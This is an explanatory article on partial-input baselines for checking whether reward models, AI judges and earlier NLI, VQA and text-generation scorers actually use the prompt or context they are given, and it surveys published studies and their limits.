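# Partial-input baselines for auditing what reward models and AI judges condition on

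## What is a partial-input baseline, and why apply one to a reward model or AI judge?

A partial-input baseline is a model that researchers train or prompt to do a task while withholding part of the normal input. Its score measures how well the task can be done from the remaining input alone. Researchers developed the technique for datasets that test language understanding and question answering about images, and have since applied it to reward models and AI judges, which score what other AI systems write. These scores are supposed to reflect how well a response answers a particular prompt, so if they stay the same when the prompt is withheld, they are measuring something else.

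*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs for testing AI judges. In one pair, the prompt is to write a syntactic inversion of the sentence "The trees were covered with snow." The first response, "The trees were not covered with snow," is wrong because it negates the sentence. The second, "Covered with snow were the trees," is correct because it reorders the sentence and keeps its meaning. A reader who sees only the responses can't tell which one was wanted, because both are grammatical and neither contains a visible mistake. If the prompt had been to negate the sentence, the first response would have been correct.

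The history of this pair supports the same point. It came from the AlpacaFarm dataset, where the instruction was only to "invert" the sentence and the preferred response was "The snow was covered with trees." Zeng and colleagues found that instruction ambiguous, reworded it, and replaced the preferred response with a correct one.

Many pairs of responses can be judged without the prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, gives an example about a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The wrong responses call the triangle obtuse because 80° is more than 90°, which anyone can reject without knowing the question. Another prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong responses discuss the environmental effects of the bombings or the shift in American public opinion. Rejecting these does require the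 prompt, because they are reasonable answers to different questions.

### Reward models and AI judges

A reward model is trained to score responses to prompts, with the score standing in for human preference or correctness. In the usual construction, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers take a language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the text into one number. They train it on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The labels can come from people, a check against a known answer, or another language model.

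In training, the model scores each response together with the prompt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to score the chosen response further above the rejected one. The standard loss, based on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a score of 3.1 has no fixed meaning by itself. Variants include outcome reward models, which learn from single responses marked correct or incorrect, and process reward models, which score each step of a chain of reasoning.

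An AI judge is a general model, usually a language model, that scores or compares responses using instructions or a rubric. It needs no special training. Lambert reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early chat benchmark. It contains the user's question, two assistants' answers, and instructions to consider qualities such as accuracy and depth, to avoid favouring an answer for its length or position, and to give a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie. With the plainest prompt in LLMBar, the judge must state only which output is better, without any explanation.

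Judges often receive more than a question and a response. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines the judge as a function that evaluates a sample conditioned on a context, which may hold task instructions, criteria, worked examples or earlier conversation. Other judges get a source document or an image to check the response against. The verdict is supposed to depend on each of these inputs, but it might not.

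*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to reward responses to open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question has its own list of weighted criteria. The judge receives the question, the response and one criterion, and returns True or False. The reward is the total weight of the criteria marked True, divided by the total of the positive weights. With criteria weighted 5 and 3 and a penalty of −2, a response that meets the first criterion and incurs the penalty earns (5 − 2)/8, or 0.375. If the judge ignores the criterion and responds only to how polished the response looks, every criterion gets the same verdict, apart from random variation. When all the weights are positive, the reward can then only be 0 or 1, however carefully someone wrote the rubric.

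### Where the scores go

An oversight signal is any score or verdict that developers use to train an AI system or to select or check its outputs. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the "policy") writes responses, a reward model or judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, sample eight responses to each question and train the policy on how each one scores relative to the others. In best-of-n selection, the system generates n responses, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one, without any retraining. Developers also use this method to build training sets from a model's own highest-scoring responses.

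Data filtering uses scores to decide which examples to keep. In a strict example from *DKL* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B Instruct rated question-answer pairs from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance, clarity and usefulness, and the researchers kept only those that scored 10. This cut the test set for one book from 2,269 pairs to 1,554. The researchers then used a related model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to grade the answers in all their experiments. Grading for benchmarks and experiments is probably the use most readers know, since many published scores for chat models come from an AI judge.

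Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, while a filter that keeps the top 30 percent of a large pool compares responses to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that adding the same constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the ranking of that prompt's responses, but it can change which responses pass the filter.

Another LLMBar pair shows how a scorer that ignores the prompt would do harm. The prompt asks for the surface area of a cube with side 4. One response is "96". The other explains the general formula, 6s², without calculating the answer. Zeng and colleagues took it from the dataset's answer to a neighbouring prompt, which asked how to do the calculation. Without the prompt, "96" looks like the worse response, and a scorer that favours full explanations regardless of the question would score the formula higher. In best-of-n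 selection, one user would get an unhelpful answer. In reinforcement learning, the same preference changes the policy itself, which may learn to explain when people ask it to calculate.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and conditioning

An artifact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the label without the reasoning the task was meant to require. Artifacts typically come from how people collected the data. For example, crowdworkers asked to write a sentence that contradicts another may keep using the same few words. In preference data, annotators might happen to mark the longer response as better in seven pairs out of ten. Checking pairs one at a time will not expose this, because each label may look sensible. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, stress that artifacts become visible only in aggregate, which is where a learning algorithm finds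 patterns.

A shortcut is a model's reliance on a feature that predicts the label in its data but is not what the task is about. It is a property of the model, whereas an artifact is a property of the dataset, and either can occur without the other. A reward model trained on data full of artifacts may still use the whole input. Another may learn a shortcut in earlier training and keep using it on a dataset where it does not help.

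An audit of a scorer checks what the scorer conditions on. A scorer conditions on an input if changing only that input changes its score. Let r(x, y) be the score of response y to prompt x. For that response, the scorer conditions on the prompt if r(x, y) differs from r(x′, y) for some other prompt x′. Including the question in a judge's input does not guarantee that the question affects the verdict.

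The definition is easy to satisfy, since even a score that changes because someone added a typo to the prompt counts as conditioning, though not a useful kind. A developer wants the score to change in the right direction. If "negation" replaces "syntactic inversion" in the snow example, the other response should score higher. Similarly, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, treat use of the full input as necessary for real inference between sentences and do not try to say what would be sufficient.

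A scorer's scores can depend on the prompt even when its rankings do not. If changing the prompt raises the scores of both responses by the same amount, the preference between them stays the same. Best-of-n compares responses to a single prompt, so such a scorer is equivalent there to one that ignores the prompt. The shift still matters for a filter that pools responses across prompts, because it can change which responses the filter keeps.

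### Auditing the data and auditing the model

Discussions of partial-input results often conflate what the data allow a model to ignore with what a particular model actually ignores.

The question about the data calls for a new model. Feng and colleagues set out the procedure in four steps, which carry over to preference pairs directly:

1. Decide which part of the input to keep, in this case the responses.
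2. Strip out everything else, here the prompts, from training and test examples alike.
3. Train a fresh model on what is left of the training examples.
4. Measure how well it does on what is left of the test examples.

The usual measure is pair accuracy, the share of response pairs that a scorer orders the same way as the human or reference label. Random guessing gets 50 percent. If the new model, which sees only the responses, does clearly better, then the responses alone carry information about the label, and any reward model trained on the full pairs could have learned to use it.

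A high score from a response-only model does not show that the full-input model ignores the prompt. The response-only model never saw a prompt, so it could only use the response. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, arguing that the partial-input baseline is a different model and its results do not show how the full-input model behaves. Srikanth and Rudinger offer a thought experiment in which a person learns a task from examples that contain giveaways but lack the relevant context. That person must rely on the giveaways, but might still learn to do the task properly if given the complete examples. Srikanth and Rudinger therefore treat a strong partial-input score only as a warning that a full-input model might be ignoring its context.

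An auditor can find out what a given model ignores by keeping the model fixed and changing its input. In the snow example, an input ablation blanks out the request. A transplant puts the two snow sentences under a prompt from another example, such as the one about the cube. A counterfactual edit rewrites the request so that the correct verdict changes in a known way, for example by replacing "syntactic inversion" with "negation".

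Elazar and colleagues test a model by replacing part of its input with material from another example and counting how often its answer changes. In sentence inference, for instance, they replace one of the two sentences with a sentence from a random example, so the correct label almost always becomes "no relation". They prefer this to deleting the sentence because a model that wasn't trained on partial inputs may behave oddly when given one, and an auditor couldn't distinguish that from a real dependence on the missing part.

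The distinction between testing a benchmark and testing a model is somewhat less clear for AI judges, because a judge usually has no training set of its own from which to remove the prompts. Instead, an auditor can run the judge with the question left out and use the verdicts to test both. Their agreement with the reference labels shows how many of the benchmark's pairs a capable model can order correctly from the responses alone. The auditor can also compare them with the same judge's verdicts on the full input to see how often leaving out the question changes its decision.

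### Why benchmark accuracy answers neither question

Developers normally choose a reward model by its accuracy on a benchmark. For most prompts in Malik and colleagues' benchmark, the model scores four responses, only one of which is correct, and accuracy is how often the correct one gets the highest score. Random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Other benchmarks use pairs of responses. All of these benchmarks compare responses to the same prompt, so they don't measure how a response's score would change if the prompt changed.

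Training doesn't force a reward model to use the prompt either. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*. There are vastly more possible responses than any dataset contains, so different examples typically have different response pairs. The loss falls as long as the model widens the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses in each pair, and the model can do this by looking only at the responses. Its preferences may then match the labels on every training example but be wrong when a familiar response appears under a new prompt.

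Two scorers can have the same accuracy even if only one of them uses the prompt. Suppose a benchmark has 100 pairs of responses. In 80 of them, the worse response can be identified without the prompt, and in the other 20 the prompt is needed. Scorer A ignores prompts, so it gets the 80 right and guesses on the rest, for an expected total of 90. Scorer B uses the prompt and gets all 20 prompt-dependent pairs right but misses 10 of the easy ones, so it also scores 90.

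A reader can't infer the 80/20 split from the score of 90 either. Finding it requires training a response-only model, which could score about 90 on this benchmark, where guessing scores 50. Malik and colleagues build the part of their benchmark that contains the atomic bomb example around off-topic responses, which should make the prompt matter more. But those responses might still differ from the good ones in length or style, and checking for that requires a response-only model.

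To tell A from B, we can rewrite the 20 prompts that matter so that the other response becomes the right one, then run both scorers again. A will repeat all 20 of its verdicts, while B will reverse all of its own if it handles the new prompts as well as it handled the old ones.

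## What did hypothesis-only and question-only baselines find?

In the imaginary benchmark above, a scorer could order 80 of the 100 pairs without the prompt. In 2018, researchers found a similar problem in real datasets for natural language inference (NLI). Each NLI example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to label how the two relate. The label is "entailment" if the premise makes the hypothesis true, "contradiction" if the premise makes it false, and "neutral" if the premise does neither. Because the label depends on both sentences, a model that sees only the hypothesis should do little better than guess.

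### Natural language inference

Two popular NLI datasets at the time were SNLI, with about 550,000 examples, and MultiNLI, with about 425,000. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses for both. For SNLI, each worker read a premise taken from a photo caption, then wrote one sentence that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. MultiNLI used a similar method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources.

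In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, a simple off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a collection of words and two-word phrases. It labeled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9 percent on genres in its training data and 52.3 percent on new ones, compared with about 35 percent for the most common label. Two other classifiers gave similar results.

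Some of those correct answers must be luck. If a classifier identifies the label in some examples and guesses among three labels in the rest, a score of 67 percent means that it identifies the label without the premise in about half of all examples, which is still a large share.

To find the cues, Gururangan and colleagues looked for words that appear with one label more often than chance would predict. Their measure was pointwise mutual information:

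PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The association score between a word and a label is zero when the word carries no information about the label, and positive when the two occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Entailed hypotheses had generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors". Neutral ones had modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" and superlatives such as "favorite". The words "nobody", "no", "never", "sleeping" and "cat" were associated with contradiction.

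The workers' task helps explain these words. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. For the contradiction, a worker wrote, "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." Adding "not" is a quick way to make a false sentence. The neutral hypothesis gave the woman a motive, providing for her family, which the premise neither confirms nor rules out. The entailed hypothesis left out details and put at least three people on the dock. All three sentences fit their labels, but when many workers use the same tricks, "not" starts to predict contradiction whatever the premise.

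"Sleeping" is a similar trick, since people in captions are usually doing something they couldn't do asleep. "Cat" was probably common because the photos included so many dogs. The instructions may also have contributed. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed hypothesis, and "animal" and "outdoors" were later among the strongest cues for entailment.

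The length of a hypothesis was another cue to its label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI had nine tokens (roughly, words), while 60 percent of entailed hypotheses had seven or fewer. Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers wrote many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise.

They then split each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText got right, and "hard" examples, which it got wrong. They trained three leading NLI models on premises and hypotheses together and tested them on both parts. The best of these, DIIN, scored 86.5 percent on SNLI overall, with 93.4 percent on the easy examples and 72.7 percent on the hard ones. On MultiNLI genres seen in training, it scored 87.6 percent on easy examples and 64.1 percent on hard ones.

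Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its models and that the models relied heavily on artifacts. Their evidence supports the first conclusion better than the second. A model that copied fastText's answers would get every hard example wrong, so DIIN, which got 72.7 percent of them right, must have been doing something else. Srikanth and Rudinger later found that models trained on SNLI can use the premise even when the hypothesis alone reveals the label.

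### Ten datasets

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, using a neural network that read only the hypothesis. On six of them, the network was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The table gives accuracy in percent on each test set, except for MultiNLI, which uses the development set because the test labels were not public. "Judged" means that people labeled sentence pairs assembled by a program, and "recast" means that researchers automatically converted examples from another language task.

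| Dataset | Source of the examples | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by crowdworkers | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | Written by crowdworkers | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SPR | Recast | 86.6 | 65.4 |
| SciTail | Judged | 66.6 | 60.0 |
| JOCI | Judged | 62.6 | 57.3 |
| FN+ | Recast | 61.1 | 57.5 |
| ADD-1 | Judged | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| DPR | Recast | 50.0 | 50.0 |
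| MPE | Judged | 42.4 | 42.4 |

Poliak and colleagues found the largest relative gains on the two datasets that crowdworkers wrote. They saw no other clear pattern in how the datasets were built, and the reasons for the gains differed between datasets.

On SPR, the hypothesis-only network beat the best published result of 80.6 percent. Many SPR hypotheses assign a property to something mentioned in the premise, such as that some experts were sentient (true) or that a campaign was sentient (false). General knowledge is enough to answer these correctly. The triangle example in RewardBench 2 is similar.

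The cue in FN+ was bad grammar. Its builders had made false hypotheses by swapping one word for another with a different meaning, which often produced nonsense such as "That is the way the system creations." In a sample that Poliak and colleagues checked by hand, 88 percent of the hypotheses that the network correctly labeled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20 percent of those it correctly labeled as not entailed. So the network could do well on SPR by using knowledge about the world and on FN+ by detecting a side effect of how the dataset was made, and the accuracy figures alone don't distinguish the two.

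A slightly earlier result is closer in form to a preference pair. In the Story Cloze task, a model reads a four-sentence story and chooses between a right and a wrong ending. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (2017) describes a classifier that saw only the endings and chose correctly 72.4 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. The best system at the time was only 2.3 points better. People had written both kinds of ending, and their style differed with the kind they were asked to write.

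### New datasets, and the same cues in text written by models

Gururangan and colleagues warned that deleting the easy examples can create new artifacts. For example, if a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains only in neutral and entailed hypotheses and begins to predict those labels. The team released its hard examples as additional test sets and recommended using them alongside the originals.

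Other researchers built new datasets to address the problem. *SWAG* (2018) asks which of four endings follows a video caption. Its builders repeatedly trained a model to pick the right ending, then replaced the wrong endings it easily rejected with ones it scored higher. They called this adversarial filtering. According to *HellaSwag* (2019), which introduced a successor to SWAG, SWAG's wrong endings came from a large surplus written by a language model, and people removed any that seemed realistic.

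In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), crowdworkers did the filtering by writing hypotheses against a trained model, trying again until it gave the wrong label or they ran out of attempts. Other workers checked the results. Each of the three rounds used a stronger model than the last. A hypothesis-only model scored 49.7, 46.3 and 42.8 percent on the three rounds, compared with 71.4 percent on SNLI. Guessing would give 33 percent, so the hypotheses still contained some cues to the label. The full-input version of the model, RoBERTa, scored 73.8 percent on the first round but only 48.9 and 44.4 percent on the other two, less than three points above the version without premises. This is partly because workers wrote those two rounds to fool RoBERTa. Lowering the hypothesis-only score had made the dataset harder, but it was still not easy to tell whether a model used the premise.

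*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) reports lower hypothesis-only scores under several new ways of eliciting examples from crowdworkers, but notes that the new data may simply have been of lower quality.

Replacing the crowdworkers with language models made the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B essentially the same instructions as SNLI's workers. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86 and 96 percent on the three resulting datasets, compared with 72 percent on SNLI. GPT-4's contradictions were especially repetitive, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared more than 10,000 times in the GPT-4 dataset's training set of about 134,000 examples.

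Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 examples from each source and agreed with 94.3 percent of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than the 92.7 percent for SNLI. A classifier trained only on SNLI hypotheses also did better on GPT-4's data (88 percent) than on SNLI, so GPT-4's hypotheses apparently contain many of the same telltale patterns as the crowdworkers', but more consistently. These are 2023 models, and newer ones may write more varied text. Still, language models write many of the responses in preference data, so a response-only test is worth running there even when the labels are accurate.

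### Visual question answering

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, such as what sport someone is playing. *VQA* (2015) introduced a dataset with about 614,000 questions on 205,000 photographs. A network given only the questions answered 50.4 percent correctly, and adding the image raised accuracy to 57.8 percent. Answering "yes" to everything scored 29.7 percent.

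In the same paper, people scored 83.3 percent with the image and 40.8 percent without it, though on a different part of the test data than the network. The question-only network did better than people who couldn't see the image. It had an advantage because it had learned from the training set which answers were common, while the people had only common sense.

Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) described some of these regularities in *Making the V in VQA Matter*. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41 percent of questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39 percent of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question beginning "Do you see a" scored 87 percent. The workers' task was again partly responsible, because they wrote their questions while looking at the photograph, and people rarely ask whether there is a clock tower unless they can see one.

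Goyal and colleagues responded by finding a second image for each question. They showed workers a question, its image and its answer, together with 24 similar images, and asked them to choose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other workers then answered the question for the new image. The resulting dataset, VQA v2, had about twice as many image-question pairs as the original. This method resembles a counterfactual edit, but it uses a second real photograph instead of altering the first.

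A question-only model gives the same answer to both images, so it can get one right but not both. Workers also found no suitable second image for 22 percent of the questions, and in about 9 percent of cases the new image had the same answer as the original. Pairing therefore reduced what a model could gain from the question alone but did not eliminate it.

Even with the paired images, a model could gain accuracy by learning that "tennis" was a common answer, because it was common in both the training and test data. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) removed this advantage by rearranging the existing examples. They grouped questions that had the same opening words and the same answer, and put each group in the training set or the test set. A model might then be trained on many "What sport" questions answered "tennis" and tested mostly on ones answered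 "skiing". They called the new splits VQA-CP, for "changing priors".

The table compares a question-only model with MCB, which also uses the image and won the 2016 VQA competition. The first three rows are from Goyal and colleagues, and the last is from Agrawal and colleagues. Figures are percentages.

| Training data | Test data | Question only | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| First VQA dataset | First VQA dataset | 48.2 | 60.4 |
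| First VQA dataset | Paired images (VQA v2) | 41.4 | 54.2 |
| Paired images (VQA v2) | Paired images (VQA v2) | 43.0 | 59.1 |
| VQA-CP v2 | VQA-CP v2 | 16.0 | 36.3 |

When Goyal and colleagues moved the models from the old test set to the new one, MCB and the question-only model each lost between six and seven points. Training on the paired images restored most of MCB's loss but little of the question-only model's, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 16. The pairs also gave direct evidence of how a particular model used the image. HieCoAtt, another model that used the image, gave the same answer to both images in 59.9 percent of pairs after training on the old data and in 49.4 percent after training on the paired images.

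Scores fell much more on VQA-CP, by 27 points for the question-only model and 23 for MCB. Agrawal and colleagues take this as further confirmation that models with access to the image were relying on the question. But VQA-CP is a severe benchmark because it changes which answers are common between training and test. A model that looks at the image and reasonably falls back on the most common answer when the picture is unclear would also lose points.

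*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that a model could score well on VQA-CP just by avoiding answers that were common in training, because those answers were rare in the test set and vice versa. Researchers developing methods to make models rely less on the question often exploited this, sometimes unintentionally, because VQA-CP had no separate validation set and they tuned their methods on the test set. Some very simple methods, including one that answered at random, beat the best published results on certain types of question.

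### Scorers of translations, dialogue and summaries

The models described so far choose a label or an answer. Around 2020, researchers began asking the same questions about models that score text written by other systems. These scoring models are the closest predecessors of today's reward models and AI judges.

One such task is quality estimation for machine translation. The scorer receives a source sentence and its translation and predicts how good the translation is, without a human translation for comparison. The source corresponds to the prompt and the translation to the response. Pretrained language models dominated a 2019 competition in this task, but Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020) argued in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* that the models' success was overestimated. Most translations in the datasets had good scores, and models could do well when they saw only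 the source or only the translation.

Clumsy phrasing probably means a translation is bad, whatever the source, so a model that sees only the translation can still give useful scores. But it would also give a high score to a fluent translation of the wrong sentence. A score based only on the source can track human ratings across a whole dataset because long or difficult sentences tend to get worse translations. It can't help anyone choose between two translations of the same sentence, though, since both get the same score. A reward model could similarly look good by predicting which prompts tend to get worse responses, if its developers measured correlation over many prompts instead of comparing responses to one prompt.

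Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, studied learned metrics for dialogue and summaries. Like a reward model, these metrics take an input x and an output y and return a score F(x, y). Researchers usually validated them by their correlation with human ratings. Durmus and colleagues point out that this correlation depends on which outputs are tested. If half of the responses are professional prose and half are ungrammatical nonsense, a grammar checker will agree closely with human raters without any information about the conversation.

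For dialogue, they compared three learned metrics with two simple measurements of the response: its length and its perplexity, which is how improbable the text is according to a language model, here GPT-2. Neither measurement uses the earlier conversation, so together they form a response-only baseline. On the TopicalChat dataset, a combination of the two agreed with human ratings significantly better than any of the learned metrics did. On PersonaChat, the combination came close to the best learned metric, USL-H. On DailyDialog, perplexity alone roughly matched USL-H, though USL-H's correlation with human ratings there was only 0.09.

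On PersonaChat, USL-H's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.50 and with response length at 0.51. Agreement with raters on these datasets was therefore poor evidence that a metric used the conversation. USL-H may still have used the conversation, since the raters may also have liked longer responses, and Durmus and colleagues say only that the metrics may rely on features such as length.

Durmus and colleagues studied metrics that were supposed to check whether a summary was faithful to its source article, and found a shortcut that a response-only baseline would miss. They compared the metrics with "density", the average length of the passages that a summary copies from the article. Calculating density requires both texts, but no understanding of either. The DAE metric had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings and 0.76 with density. For FactCC, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.59.

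Copying is a reasonable sign of faithfulness when some systems copy a lot and others invent things. Across 16 summarization systems, density, which measures copying, identified the more faithful of two systems 81 percent of the time, slightly more often than either DAE or FactCC. The best recent systems, however, were faithful while using mostly their own words, so density could no longer separate them. Among these systems, DAE and FactCC each identified the more faithful one only about 38 percent of the time, worse than chance.

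## What can a partial-input score prove, and what can it not?

A response-only baseline would have missed the copying cue in the summary metrics, so a low partial-input score does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. A high score also does not show that full-input models ignore the rest of the input, or that the baseline relied on a superficial cue.

### Patterns that need both inputs

Suppose each example in a dataset contains one bit from the prompt and one from the response. The label is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match.

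| Prompt bit | Response bit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the four rows are equally common, a model given only the prompt bit or only the response bit can predict the label with at most 50 percent accuracy, however powerful it is. A model given both bits can reach 100 percent by checking whether they match.

Something similar could happen in preference data. Suppose annotators preferred the longer response when the prompt ended in a question mark and the shorter one when it didn't. If half the prompts end in a question mark, length alone predicts nothing and a response-only baseline scores 50 percent. A reward model that also receives the prompt could order every pair correctly by checking for a question mark and counting words.

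A good benchmark would produce the same score, so the baseline can't distinguish it from the one with the question marks. If half the prompts in a set of pairs like the snow example asked for an inversion and half for a negation, the right answer would depend on the request, so a response-only model would also get 50 percent.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives an example with four two-word reviews. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model can get all four right by learning what "not" means or by memorizing the phrases. A model that memorized them would mislabel "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". A developer could make memorizing the phrases useless by adding each one again with the opposite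 label, but that would leave nothing to learn.

Feng and colleagues built two artificial versions of SNLI to show how a baseline can miss an obvious pattern. In one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only model can only guess, because it sees the same sentence with all three labels. A full-input model can read the answer. This trick is easy to catch with a premise-only baseline, so in the other version they split the answer between the two sentences. They added one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the combination gave the label:

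| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| **C in premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and column contains each label once. A single code word therefore doesn't help predict the label, so neither a premise-only nor a hypothesis-only baseline can detect the pattern.

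To look for such patterns in real data, Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only BERT model one extra word, the last noun of the premise. This raised its accuracy on the original SNLI from 70.1 to 74.6 percent. Without the noun, the model got 29.9 percent of the examples wrong, so the gain of 4.5 points amounts to 15 percent of these "hard" examples.

In one of them, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying." The hypothesis-only model predicted "entailment". With the word "camera" added, it correctly predicted "contradiction", and the most similar training examples also involved children, cameras and crying. Feng and colleagues call the noun an artifact because it looks useless to a person. That is debatable here, since people tend to smile for cameras, but the model still solved a supposedly hard example without seeing the rest of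 the premise.

Word overlap is a simpler joint cue, which can't be detected from either sentence alone. A model might answer "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, and so conclude from "The dog chased the cat" that the cat chased the dog. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tests for this with new sentence pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

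A baseline can also fail because its model is too weak to pick up cues that are present in the input. On MultiNLI, Elazar and colleagues used T5, a larger pretrained model, and reached 61.7 percent from the hypothesis alone, about six points more than Poliak and colleagues' network.

SWAG, the dataset built by adversarial filtering, shows the same risk. Early models scored 59 percent on it, but BERT later scored 86 percent. Feng and colleagues take this as a sign that filtering may make a dataset just hard enough to fool the filter. BERT's score alone doesn't prove that it used artifacts, since it may have been better at the task.

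### What the full-input model uses

Now suppose the prompt bit and the response bit both equal the label. A response-only baseline scores 100 percent, as do a full-input model that uses only the response bit and one that uses only the prompt bit. An auditor can't distinguish the two full-input models by their accuracy on this dataset. The auditor has to test each model on a combination the dataset lacks, such as a prompt bit of 0 with a response bit of 1, and see which bit its answer matches.

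Preference data contain this kind of redundancy whenever the response that better answers the prompt also differs in some other way, for example by being longer. A reward model could rank such a pair correctly either by checking the responses against the prompt or by comparing their lengths.

A gap between partial-input and full-input accuracy is some evidence that the full-input model uses the rest of the input. When Srikanth and Rudinger trained RoBERTa on SNLI, it scored 70 percent with the hypothesis alone and 91 percent with both the premise and the hypothesis. If 70 percent is close to the most that any model could get from the hypothesis alone, the full-input model must sometimes use the premise. But it might use the premise only when the hypothesis contains no cue to the label, and rely on the cue otherwise.

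Srikanth and Rudinger therefore tested examples that did contain cues. They selected SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labeled correctly, then rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed, and left the hypothesis alone. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert." In the original premise, the girl walks an ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, she rides the ox through the Sahara, which entails it.

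They edited 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes. The table gives the full-input model's accuracy, in percent, on the edited examples.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The average is 73 percent. A model that ignored the premise would have repeated its old answers, and every answer that had been correct would now be wrong. RoBERTa was therefore using the premise, even in examples chosen as likely to contain artifacts.

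Another 300 examples came from a related task in which the model decides whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. If a man is sitting in a restaurant, for example, learning that he is browsing a menu makes it less likely that he is eating. Here Srikanth and Rudinger edited the hypothesis and kept the new information the same. The model was right about 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

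These results don't rule out that the model sometimes relies on artifacts. It correctly labeled only 21 of the 50 examples that an edit changed from neutral to entailed. In the related task, it sometimes remained highly confident in the old label after the edit, which Srikanth and Rudinger attribute to strong artifacts. The study also covers only one type of model.

Elazar and colleagues tested more models and datasets by swapping premises, and their results varied. On MultiNLI, nearly every swap should have changed the model's answer, but the 12 models they trained changed their answers only 47 to 82 percent of the time. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset, models changed their answers at least 97 percent of the time. Yet partial-input baselines beat always guessing the most common label by 32 to 71 points on the reading comprehension datasets, compared with 20 to 30 points on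 MultiNLI. The strength of the baseline was therefore a poor guide to which parts of the input the models used.

The same model can score differently on the same dataset depending on its prompt. With no worked examples, GPT-3 changed its answer after 93 percent of the MultiNLI premise swaps. With three sets of examples, this fell to 62 percent, even though its ordinary accuracy rose. A high score on this test also has limits. A model that relies on word overlap would do well, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

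Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, report a similar split among AI judges that read a log of an AI agent's work and identify the step that caused the agent to fail. In 311 logs from an agent that plays text games, the benchmark's builders created each failure by inserting an instruction into one step, which also left the steps after the error without any reasoning. A rule that picks the last step containing any reasoning, regardless of what the reasoning says, is right in 310 of the 311 logs.

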